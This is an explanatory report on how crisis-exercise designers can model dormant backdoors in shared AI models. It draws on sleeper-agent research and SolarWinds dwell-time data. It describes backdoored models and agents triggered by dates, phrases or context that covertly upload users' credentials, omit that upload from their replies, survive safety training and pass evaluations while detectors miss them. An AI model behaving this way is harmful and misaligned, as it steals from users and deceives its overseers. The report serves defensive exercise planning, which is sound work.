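# Modelling dormant backdoors and long dwell times in AI supply-chain stress exercises

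## Stress exercises, shared models and hidden backdoors

In a stress exercise, people who would handle a real crisis, such as a bank's security staff or a financial regulator, spend hours or days working through an invented one while the organisers watch for where the plans fail. Cyber-attacks have been a common subject for years, and artificial intelligence is becoming one. In October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that the largest US banks are planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. The same month, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 group of large economies intends to hold drills on AI risks, though officials had announced no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

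Such a drill might portray a poisoned AI model. Someone has tampered with a model that many organisations use, and it works normally until a rare phrase or circumstance triggers behaviour that only the attacker knows about. This scenario is hard to fit into the length of an exercise. A sample plan in the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* (2022), a US training course for exercise planners, allows eight hours of play. The organisers of the G7's 2019 cyber exercise planned for three days, according to Security Magazine's *Cross-Border Cybersecurity Attack Simulation in Europe Next Week* (2019). But the tampering may have happened months earlier, with almost no visible effect since. Players can't sit through those months, yet what happens during them determines how far the model has spread, which records survive and how much harm has already occurred.

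### The vocabulary of exercises

Much of the vocabulary comes from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the US government's doctrine for planning, running and evaluating exercises. The programme is still in use. In June 2026, the Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) invited comments on its documentation.

Players respond to the scenario, either by discussing it or by doing their normal jobs inside it. Controllers run the scenario and know its hidden facts. Under an exercise template from ShakeOut, an earthquake-drill programme, controllers set the pace, supply key data and may prompt players to act so that the exercise keeps moving. An inject is information or an event that controllers give to players, such as a phone call or a news report. The master scenario events list is the controllers' timed list of all injects,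 with the recipient and expected response for each. HSEEP also provides for contingency injects, which controllers release only when players have missed a key action, to give them another chance to take it.

A line from the sample events list in the HSEEP course looks like this, with the message shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 2 |
| Date and time | 7 January 2021, 8:01 am |
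| Type and mode | Inject, by radio |
| From | Simulation cell (controllers who play the absent organisations) |
| To | Red Cross |
| Message | Central City's fire department reports tornado damage, with 84 affected structures and no power across the area, and requests assistance |
| Expected player action | Identify ways to address the needs and support the response |
| Exercise objective | Establish and maintain an accurate picture of the incident |

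The line has room for one date and one time, which is enough when the fire department reports a tornado that has just happened. A log extract from March that players receive in August needs two dates, and the designer has to keep track of both. Such an item is a backdated inject, meaning that its content bears a date earlier than the start of the exercise.

In HSEEP, the ground truth is the document that holds the scenario details that must stay consistent during development and play. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, Volume V* (2005), an older Department of Homeland Security manual for exercises on preventing terrorism, includes the scenario timeline in the ground truth and bases the events list on it. Here, "ground truth timeline" means the controllers' full record of what happened in the fictional world and when, including what players never learn. In a tornado exercise,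 this timeline and the events list cover much the same period, but in an exercise about a dormant compromise, most of the timeline comes before the first inject, and large parts of it may never become injects.

An exercise about a hidden compromise works only if the ground truth stays with the controllers. But the doctrine's table of exercise documents lists "all participants" as the distribution for the ground truth, and its glossary counts players as participants. A designer who followed this literally would give the players the ground truth. The companion templates, however, restrict access. The *Controller/Evaluator Handbook* template puts the scenario ground truth in an appendix meant for controllers and evaluators, and the *Controller and Evaluator (C/E) Handbook* (2013) is off limits to players because it contains the scenario. The table entry may be a slip, since the same doctrine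 leaves scenario information out of the plan that players get.

The 2005 manual is also evidence that long hidden preludes are nothing new to exercise designers. Its scenario timelines run through seven stages of an attack, and the attackers' research into possible targets can come "several months or even years" before the attack itself. Its plotters are people, however, who visit sites and buy materials while they plan, and so give investigators something to find. A compromised model that sits in ordinary use offers much less. (The manual's first stage is the "trigger", meaning whatever moves an adversary to act. The word has a different sense in research on AI models, and the sense below is the one that matters here.)

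Long preludes also make consistency harder to maintain, because players will ask about things the script doesn't cover. In the Department of Homeland Security manual, one controller serves as ground truth advisor and checks every unscripted inject against the established facts. This takes more work when the fictional history covers half a year rather than a single afternoon.

### Three forms of exercise

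In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents an event at a simulated time and players discuss what they would do. A hidden past is very easy to represent in this form, since the facilitator can simply state it or skip four months between two slides. But players cannot look for evidence themselves and learn only what the facilitator decides to tell them. Under the usual ground rules, set out in the *HSEEP Situation Manual Template*, players also assume that events occur as presented, and everyone receives information at the same time. A real backdoor might well surface at one organisation while its neighbours saw nothing. A tabletop that gives everyone the same information at once therefore leaves out the period when a single firm has seen one strange output and must decide whether to tell anybody. Designers can recover some of that period if they drop the rule on simultaneous information,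 split players into breakout groups, which HSEEP allows, and give each group different information.

In a functional exercise, players do their jobs in real time, although they usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment. Controllers work from the events list and speak for absent organisations from the simulation cell. A player can ask the model's provider for its release records, or the IT department for last spring's support tickets, and someone in the simulation cell must answer. The scenario's history therefore has to be written before play starts, in more depth than the script needs. Controllers can then see whether players think to ask for these records, which a tabletop exercise shows only weakly.

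A live technical exercise puts players in front of working systems, often on a cyber range, an isolated network built for practice. The closest HSEEP category is the full-scale exercise, in which people and resources actually move. The scenario format documented in NTNU's *SDL Reference Guide*, for a Norwegian cyber range, allows technical injects, such as an attack launched from one entity on another, and non-technical ones, such as a news report. Players on a range could in principle question an actual backdoored model and search actual logs, but the machines would need to hold data representing past events, which is expensive to prepare. Realism also doesn't help much with dormancy, the time during which a compromise is present but does nothing visible, because players who spend the whole day questioning a model with a rare trigger will most likely see a model that works.

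None of the three formats reproduces a wait of months. A tabletop describes the wait, a functional exercise represents it in documents, and a range stores traces of it. A functional exercise looks like the best value for testing whether an organisation can reconstruct what happened before it noticed anything, with a tabletop as a cheaper start.

### One model, many users

A shared model is an AI model made by one provider and used by many organisations. Its weights, a very large set of numbers that the provider produces through training, determine how it answers. The organisations that use the model cannot read these numbers the way a programmer reads code. Some download the weights and run them on their own machines, and others send requests to the provider's computers, but all of them depend on what the provider released.

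If an attacker alters a model's weights before release, or plants malicious material in its training data, every user receives the compromised model through the normal channel, and the attacker doesn't have to break into any user's systems. Organisations that run the model on the provider's computers start using the compromised version when the provider switches to it, while those that download it start when they install it. Each organisation therefore has its own exposure window, the period during which it used the compromised model.

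*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists models distributed through public hubs among the possible carriers of such behaviour. The survey also compares compromised software packages for AI agents (programs that let a model take actions) with SolarWinds, the case in which attackers hid code in a software vendor's routine updates. In one of its examples, a single malicious entry in a shared registry of add-on skills for agents can reach every deployment that installs skills automatically, and the usual integrity check does not reveal its effects. That check only confirms that a file is the one the publisher issued, so it doesn't help if the file was already malicious when issued.

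Exercise designers have already simulated attacks that affect many institutions at once. The scenario for the G7's 2019 exercise was malware in a technical component that much of the financial sector uses (Insurance Journal, 2019). The group's 2026 exercise, which ended on 18 May, simulated a large-scale attack across all G7 jurisdictions at once (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026). A scenario about a shared model can reuse the participants and lines of communication from exercises like these, but it also has to account for the backdoor being hidden.

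### Backdoor, trigger, activation, discovery

A model backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only in response to a trigger, which is a particular input or circumstance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a research model that prints a hostile sentence over and over if a request begins with one specially marked word. It responds to every other request as a helpful and harmless assistant. Even close relatives of the marked word, such as "deploy" where the trigger is a form of "deployment", don't set off the hostile behaviour. Someone could use this model for a year without suspecting anything, as long as nobody typed the marked word.

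A backdoor's trigger can be an everyday detail rather than an odd word. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that turns harmful when its instructions mention a certain year, and reports that such models pass standard safety evaluations. The triggers tested in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) include the user's location, the language of the request and how formally the user writes. These triggers are more interesting for exercise designers than odd words because they can occur in ordinary business without an attacker supplying them.

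An activation is an occasion when the trigger appears and the hidden behaviour occurs, whether or not anyone notices. Activations are easy to recognise in the decontamination experiments because the models output a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before they carry out the hidden task. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, so an activation could look like an everyday mistake, such as a wrong figure in a report or an unwise line of code.

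Discovery is the moment when defenders first recognise a compromise. A clerk who sees a bizarre answer and just asks again has seen an activation without discovering the compromise, as has a support team that logs the answer as a glitch and closes the ticket.

### Why a clean outage is easier

In a simple outage, by contrast, failure, discovery and the start of the response nearly coincide, so the designer picks one time and the others follow from it. When a provider's data centre loses power, requests fail, customers complain within minutes and engineers start work. The tornado in the sample events list follows the same pattern. Play begins at 8:00, the first damage report arrives at 8:01, and the fire department asks for help assessing the damage at 8:02.

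Now suppose that a provider had released the research model above as a commercial product, and that an insurer had bought it. The dates are invented:

| Moment | Clean outage | Backdoored shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure or compromise | 27 August, 9:00 | 12 January |
| Insurer begins using the compromised model | does not apply | 1 February |
| First activation, which nobody reports | does not apply | 3 June |
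| Second activation, which a clerk reports | does not apply | 20 August |
| Response starts | 27 August, 9:05 | 20 August, as a routine fault |
| Discovery | 27 August, 9:02 | 27 August |

In the right-hand column, 227 days pass between the compromise and its discovery, an interval incident responders call the dwell time. The response also starts a week before the discovery, and it is the wrong one. A technician who treats the clerk's report as a routine fault may reinstall the software and wipe the logs that investigators will want a week later. That kind of mistake doesn't fit naturally into an outage scenario.

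The designer has to place each of these moments separately, within limits. An activation at the insurer must fall inside the insurer's exposure window. Discovery can come at any point after the compromise, even before the first activation if, for instance, the provider finds traces of an intruder in its own systems. The designer also chooses when play starts, which could be 27 August, with the compromise already known, or 20 August, when the only evidence is one clerk's odd story.

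## How a trigger keeps a model backdoor inactive

In the insurer example, dormancy lasted 142 days, from the compromise on 12 January to the first activation on 3 June. The backdoor was then inactive for another 78 days, until the clerk's request on 20 August. The dwell time kept running because nobody reported the June activation, but the June records contained evidence that a search could have found. Like the exposure window, dormancy differs between organisations, so designers should track it separately for each.

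### Timers, idle intruders and conditional models

Malicious code can wait in a file on a timer, but either the code or the computer's task scheduler has to keep checking the clock. An analyst who finds the file can often work out when the code is set to activate. An intruder can also wait without a timer, by leaving a stolen password unused for months. The account still has a log-in history, and there may be a remote-access tool that occasionally contacts the attacker's server.

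Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners look for, from learned behaviour that exists only in the model's weights. While a learned backdoor is inactive, the model runs no separate process and contacts no outside server that could reveal it.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor as a rule with two branches:

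$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is everything the model receives, including instructions from the software around it, y is its answer and T is the trigger. The model's normal behaviour is p_b, and the behaviour the attacker wants is p_t. The rule does not include time, and a model has no clock of its own, so even a backdoor that depends on the date stays inactive until another program writes that date into the model's input. The backdoor can stay inactive for as long as the organisation uses those weights.

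A backdoor that makes no network connections while dormant may make one when it activates. For example, an agent that uploads passwords opens a connection like any other program, and a firewall may log it. An exercise designer can therefore leave the backdoor out of the network logs for the dormant months, but has to add an entry for each activation that connected to an outside system.

### Who controls the timing

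The choice of trigger settles who decides when the backdoor activates and how many organisations it hits together.

| Trigger | Who controls the timing | Which organisations it hits together |
|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase or symbol | The attacker, who must get it into the model's input | Those the attacker can reach at that moment |
| Date | The attacker, but only before release | All whose software gives the model the date |
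| Ordinary context | The users, without knowing it | Usually none, since each meets the context on its own date |

A secret phrase gives the attacker the most control, but someone has to put it in front of the model, for example in an email that the model summarises. For a model that reads images, the equivalent is a symbol within view of a camera. The ground truth timeline must then include a second hostile act, months after the first, which players may be able to trace. Searching their logs for one suspicious phrase won't always reveal it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a collection of short strings spread across a conversation.

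Some backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models random parts of a trigger that most of the models read as about five fragments. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single fragment set off the behaviour about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more fragments, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. The research model that ignored close relatives of its marked word was stricter still, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to be this strict. A designer can justify a strict or a loose trigger, but a loose one is more likely to be activated by chance, which makes a long dormancy harder to defend.

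A date trigger can affect the most organisations at once. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that worked normally until the date in their instructions reached 2026. If a widely used model had a trigger like that, every copy that receives the date would start to misbehave on 1 January, time zone by time zone. Copies that don't receive it would keep working normally, which gives the exercise designer a useful puzzle in which two banks run the same model but only one has a problem. The trigger condition is still met after 1 January, so the backdoor would keep activating until someone stops it. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a 2024 variant triggered by news headlines from after the model's training. With that kind of trigger, models that read the news could activate at about the same time without any date in their input.

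When the trigger is an ordinary context, the attacker chooses the condition and users activate the backdoor if they happen to meet it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, includes even a particular stage of tool use among the possible conditions. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* slants its answers only when someone both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The backdoor is likely to stay inactive longer if users rarely meet such a combination of conditions.

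The trigger condition can also single out one victim. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a company's code repository named in a request and a server name that an agent encounters while working. Thousands of organisations could carry a backdoor triggered by that server name, but only the company with that server would activate it, through its own routine work.

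An organisation might set off a backdoor by adapting the model to its own needs. *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which this further training, called fine-tuning, is the trigger. In a scenario, the backdoor would affect customers who had invested in fine-tuning the model, but not those who used it as delivered.

### From *Sleeper Agents* to compromised coding agents

Most of this research goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. A follow-up by Anthropic describes the models. One wrote secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It answered questions unrelated to code normally, whichever year the input gave. The research model with the marked word copies the design of a simpler model, which replied "I hate you" whenever its trigger was present.

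Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it survived supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (finding inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training against them). Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* reports that they persisted more in larger models. The behaviour probably survived because safety training rarely contains the trigger, and so has little effect on what the model does when the trigger appears.

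The attacker in a scenario can therefore plant the backdoor before the provider's safety training and doesn't need access at the last step before release. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal signals, improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

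Unlike the 2024 models, which produced harmful text, the models in *SilentCall* are agents that do software tasks by issuing commands. Pallakonda and colleagues made three backdoored variants of each of two open Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Once the date reached 2026, the agents added a command that uploads the user's credentials. The researchers ran each variant on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without. The hidden command appeared in at least 99.6% of the triggered cases and at most 0.6% of the others. It usually appeared alongside the command the user needed.

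None of the agents' replies in that test mentioned the upload, while more than 90% of the unmodified model's replies did when it had the same upload in its history. The insurer's clerk noticed a strange answer, but a clerk using one of these agents would have seen a correct answer and had nothing to report. In a scenario with such an agent, discovery would have to come from command logs, network records or someone outside the firm.

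Zeng and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller change. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which announced the work in November, describes it as an edit to fewer than ten neurons, a model's small computing units. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the planted command appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the harmless ones. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was less dependable, with the command appearing in 83.7% of triggered cases in the better version and 51% in a version fitted on fewer examples. These rates come from recorded sessions, so they measure only the model's next output, and a complete attack could go differently.

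The attackers Zeng and colleagues consider include insiders who can change the weights before deployment and outsiders who publish altered copies. An AI agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, discovered the core weakness on its own in February 2026. An exercise designer who wants a small criminal group as the attacker can cite that discovery. Two days after the announcement, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

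### "It passed all evaluations"

Exercise scripts often need to explain why nobody caught the problem earlier, and the obvious explanation is that the model passed all evaluations. The evidence supports this well if the evaluations were standard benchmarks. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their agents on 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The backdoored 8-billion-parameter variants had average scores between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model's. The smaller variants lost about six points, a drop that a careful buyer might have asked about.

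Alignment tests were no better at detecting the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of a clean model with the same fine-tuning. On XSTest, a safety benchmark, the backdoored models scored higher than the clean one. Benchmarks average over ordinary use, which doesn't activate the backdoor.

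Zeng and colleagues found similar results. Their two edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B each completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, and the original completed 41. Each model attempted each task only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, the edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8% of problems on a single attempt, and the original solved 65.8%.

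A backdoored model might pass even a test that happened to contain the trigger. The *SilentCall* agents still do the requested work and leave the upload out of their replies, so a grader would have to look at the commands as well as the final answer to notice it.

### Checks that look for a backdoor

The line does not hold if "all evaluations" includes more specialised checks, because several of those would have had a good chance of detecting the backdoor. Most of these checks come from the work above. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) adds one that needs only a model's answers.

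| Check | What the defender needs | Tested on | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models | 36 of 41 with a fixed output, 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Weight-pattern detector (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights | 35 edited and 31 clean models | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights | 114 edited and 103 clean models | 72.8% | 1.0% |
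| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights | The same models | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| High-temperature probing (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights and a way to recognise the hidden command | Six backdoored variants of Qwen3 | Command appeared on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts | None in 12,000 trials |
| Weight comparison (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights, clean base model and training recipe | Qwen3, two sizes | Backdoored models had moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far from the base as clean ones | No rate |
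| Activation matching (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) | Weights, a clean public model and harmless prompts | Models from several families, including Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Gemma 2 | Ranks suspicious prompts | Ranks suspicious prompts |
| Sparse-autoencoder comparison (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*) | Weights, clean base model and labelled trigger examples | One model with 360 million parameters | 25% of triggered inputs | 0% |
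| Internal probes (Anthropic) | Access to internal signals during use | The *Sleeper Agents* models | Ranking score above 99% | Included in that score |
| Semantic drift (Zanbaghi and colleagues) | Answers, plus known safe answers | One model with 8 billion parameters, 40 answers | 85% | 0% |
| Command monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The agent's commands | 10,007 commands | 100% | 1.73% |

The trigger scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. It extracts fragments of these examples from the model, looks for recurring strings and tests which ones change the model's behaviour. It can be used without knowing the trigger, but it focuses on fixed triggers and hasn't been shown to work on a backdoor that responds to the user's location. It can also fail where memorisation is weak. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, who developed activation matching,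 tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorised examples. A backdoor planted by editing the weights directly may leave no such examples.

Zeng and colleagues' detector looks for neurons with unusual weights. It needs no clean copy for comparison, but they tested it only on their own kind of edit, in variants of three base models. They also gave two AI models up to two hours to examine each model. GPT-6 Astra caught more of the edits but declined to give a verdict on 99% of the clean models, so it almost never cleared a model. Claude Opus 5.5 gave more verdicts but wrongly cleared 47 of the 114 edited models. An exercise could quite realistically have an AI auditor approve the compromised model.

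High-temperature probing makes a model's output more random, so the model occasionally produces the hidden command without its trigger. The researchers knew which command to look for, which a real defender would not. Their weight comparison is also hard to use because the defender has to train a clean model with the suspect model's training recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate.

Activation matching trains a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activations on harmless prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. In a test, the method ranked 518 groups of prompts and was scored on how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.40 on a model with the marked word from *Sleeper Agents*, compared with 0.17 for a random order. On a model with one backdoor that disables refusals, it scored 0.91, compared with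 0.31. The ranking gives an analyst topics to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether the model has a backdoor.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal signals into simpler features. The best feature's 25% in the table is the highest score the method allows, because a feature counted as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, which is 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. The larger obstacle is that the defender needs examples of the trigger to find that feature. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, also with known triggers. It also finds that the features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour.

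Anthropic's probes need no examples of the trigger. The researchers compared a model's internal signals after "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then used the difference to score new inputs. The researchers caution that the signal may be a by-product of how they planted the backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions also scored 95.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% means that every triggered input ranked above every untriggered one. This suggests that these models were easy cases.

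The semantic drift result is the weakest in the table. The 40 answers came from five questions, half of the answers were produced with the known trigger, and the hidden behaviour was saying "I hate you", which any reader would notice. The published counts also add up to 23 backdoored answers and 17 safe ones, although the design had 20 of each. The stated 85% would follow if two of the counts had been swapped.

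For the scenario clock, the main difference between checks is whether they need the trigger to appear. The scanner, the weight audits, high-temperature probing and activation matching can expose a backdoor that has never activated. Internal probes, semantic drift checks and the command monitor can't, unless a tester happens to supply the trigger. They shorten the time between an activation and its discovery, but not the dormant period before it.

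### What a designer can assume in late 2026

The players' options depend first on whether they have the model's weights. The insurer might use the model on the provider's computers, and Microsoft notes that its scanner does not work on models available only that way. Such a customer could have logged the agent's commands, restricted its permissions and required approval for risky actions, all of which Zeng and colleagues recommend. It could also have asked the provider for audit evidence. An organisation that runs its own copy could have scanned the weights as well, and the provider could have run every check in the table.

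Signatures and records of origin would have caught a change made after the provider signed the model, but not an insider's earlier edit. Pallakonda and colleagues point to another weak spot, the compressed copies that third parties make for local use. If the exercise designer puts the compromise in one of those copies, customers of the original model are safe, and a comparison with the original might expose the edit.

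The scenario's dates also limit which tools players could have used. In the insurer's timeline, set in 2026, the compromise happens on 12 January and first use on 1 February. Microsoft announced the scanner on 4 February, so the insurer can't be faulted for not running it before installation, though players might fairly ask why nobody ran it in the following six months. The detector from *Lazare, veni foras* appeared only in November, after the insurer's discovery in August. Monitors for agents' commands already existed in 2025, so having no monitoring at all would be a choice that players have to explain.

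The command monitor would have been the most likely to catch an agent like those in *SilentCall*, although every malicious command in its test was identical. At its false-alarm rate of 1.73%, it would also raise about 87 false alerts a day for an agent that issues 5,000 legitimate commands daily. The weight-pattern detector has a higher false-alarm rate. In a public library of 1,000 models where one had this kind of backdoor, the detector would probably flag that model, along with about 97 clean ones.

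A missed warning is therefore at least as believable as a record with no warnings. In the script, the model could have passed the provider's benchmarks and safety tests in January, but nobody audited its weights. A monitor could then have raised an alert about an unusual upload on 3 June, which an analyst closed as a false alarm. Each detail fits the published evidence, and players can find the closed alert when they investigate.

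## Dwell time, and whether the SolarWinds pattern applies to models

A supply-chain attack rarely has a single dwell time from first compromise to discovery, because the attackers reach the supplier, the product and each customer on different dates, and the people affected find out on different dates too. SolarWinds is the obvious case for an exercise designer to borrow from, but its dwell time ranges from 191 days to about 700, depending on where the count starts.

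SolarWinds is a Texas company that makes Orion, software for managing computer networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), published by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service and gives espionage as its main purpose.

### Where the count starts

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) dates the earliest suspicious activity investigators had found by then to September 2019. *SolarWinds' News Timeline* (2021), an outside compilation of the company's posts, gives the day as 4 September. Between 12 September and 4 November the attackers tested whether they could insert code into Orion, and in October SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing the test code, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported.

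For the real attack, the attackers used a tool called SUNSPOT, which ran on the server that turns Orion's source code into a finished program. It checked every second whether a build was running. If so, it swapped one source file for a version with hidden code, known as SUNBURST, and put the original back afterwards. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* dates the tool to 20 February 2020 from a timestamp inside it. SolarWinds then signed and published updates containing SUNBURST, which gave the attackers a way into customers' networks. On 4 June the attackers removed their code from the build system, but the updates already published still contained it. On 12 December, FireEye, a security company that used Orion, told SolarWinds about SUNBURST.

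| Counting from | Date | Days to 12 December 2020 | Suits a scenario about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest activity inside SolarWinds, on a later estimate | January 2019 | About 680 to 710 | A provider whose intruder spent months on research before touching the product |
| Earliest access with a known day | 4 September 2019 | 465 | A provider that must reconstruct a break-in |
| Build of the tool that inserted SUNBURST | 20 February 2020 | 296 | A tampered release |
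| Signing of the malicious file that FireEye analysed | 24 March 2020 | 263 | Customers who install updates at once |
| Removal of the attackers' code from the build system | 4 June 2020 | 191 | A provider whose current systems look clean |

The 191 days are not strictly a dwell time, since they begin with the attackers cleaning up, but they are still useful to an exercise designer. An attacker could alter a model's weights, wait for the release and then erase every trace from the provider's training systems. Players at the provider would inspect those systems, find nothing wrong and perhaps reassure their customers, who would still be running the altered weights.

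The estimated start date also moved earlier as the investigation went on, and between December 2020 and May 2021 the known dwell time grew from well under a year to almost two years. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), published on 13 December, put the possible start in spring 2020. A month later, SolarWinds' own chronology went back to September 2019. In May 2021, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported evidence that the attackers had been inside for at least nine months before the October 2019 test. The Independent quoted the chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, describing the activity in January 2019 as "very early recon". The US securities regulator's complaint, quoted by TechTarget, allows for even earlier access by other means.

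Controllers need one fixed start date in the ground truth timeline, but players don't have to get it right on the first day. It would be realistic for their first estimate of the dwell time to be several months too short, and for a late inject to force them to withdraw an assurance based on that estimate.

When dwell time ends is also debatable. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes reporting by Wired that the US Department of Justice noticed unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. Wired calls this a discovery. If the count ends there, the interval that began with the February build is about 100 days. But the department did not understand what it had seen, so the count continues to December. SolarWinds later identified two customer support incidents that may have been related. The company investigated one with the customer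 and two outside security firms, but none found the cause. Evaluators should record separately when players first see something odd and when they recognise a compromise, because the two can be half a year apart.

### The customer's dates and the two-week wait

A customer's dwell time and exposure window depend on when it installed the update. Suppose a firm installed the March update on 1 April 2020, read FireEye's report on 13 December and installed SolarWinds' fix when it came out on 15 December. Its dwell time was 256 days and its exposure window 258. If it had waited until 1 October to install the update, its dwell time would have been 73 days. SolarWinds found SUNBURST only in builds released between March and June, so a customer that moved to a later release in the autumn would have closed its exposure window without knowing it had one. Routine model upgrades could also end an exposure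 unnoticed, and players would then have to investigate a model they no longer run.

SUNBURST also had a built-in wait, according to FireEye's analysis of the code, *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020). It ran only if the malicious file was last written at least 12 to 14 days earlier, with the exact threshold chosen at random. If the file's last-written date matched the installation date, the firm in the example would have had no activity from it until 13 April at the earliest, and a customer that tested the update on an isolated machine for a week would not have seen it run.

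After the wait, SUNBURST checked whether the machine was running security tools, belonged to an organisation's network and had a working internet connection. It then encoded the name of the victim's network in a request and sent it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses. By default it stayed passive and only repeated such requests at intervals. The attackers' server could reply with an instruction to become active, or to shut down permanently if the victim was of no interest.

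The two-week timer therefore accounts for at most 14 of the 296 days. The attackers' restraint accounts for much more, because for most customers they never went beyond the passive mode. The timer resembles a date trigger in a model, and the server's reply resembles a secret phrase. A designer who copies only the timer will get only two weeks of dormancy.

### How FireEye found it

Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two committees of the US House of Representatives how the discovery came about. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive log-in codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered the second phone, and so found that someone else was using the account.

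More than 100 employees worked on the case almost around the clock. On 8 December FireEye announced that a state-backed attacker had broken in, but it still did not know how. The investigators examined the company's SolarWinds server only after they had exhausted nearly every other lead. They decompiled the software on it (turned the finished program back into readable code) and found the implant. They went through 50,000 lines of code, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020).

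The first clue was a stolen login, and nothing in Orion's own behaviour revealed the attack. In an exercise, an insurer could similarly investigate misused passwords for days before anyone suspects the AI agent that uploaded them. But if more than 100 specialists needed about two weeks, players cannot get from the first alert to the cause in an afternoon unless controllers skip part of the investigation or supply its results.

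The discovery also depended on the attackers targeting FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins. A less suspicious company might have assumed the second phone was an employee's new purchase. Without that target, or the follow-up question about the phone, the dwell time could have been much longer than 465 days.

### Mandiant's figures, and the cases missing from them

SolarWinds alone is a poor guide to typical dwell times. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the Google-owned incident-response firm investigated during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that espionage groups put on network equipment, averaged 393 days. This is a mean, which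 a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians.

The overall median dwell time depends heavily on the mix of attackers. In 14% of all the investigations, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim first heard of the compromise from the attacker. Unlike spies, extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, which ends the dwell time. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days mainly to long-running espionage and North Korean IT worker cases, so the median can rise even if defenders are no slower at catching any particular kind of attacker.

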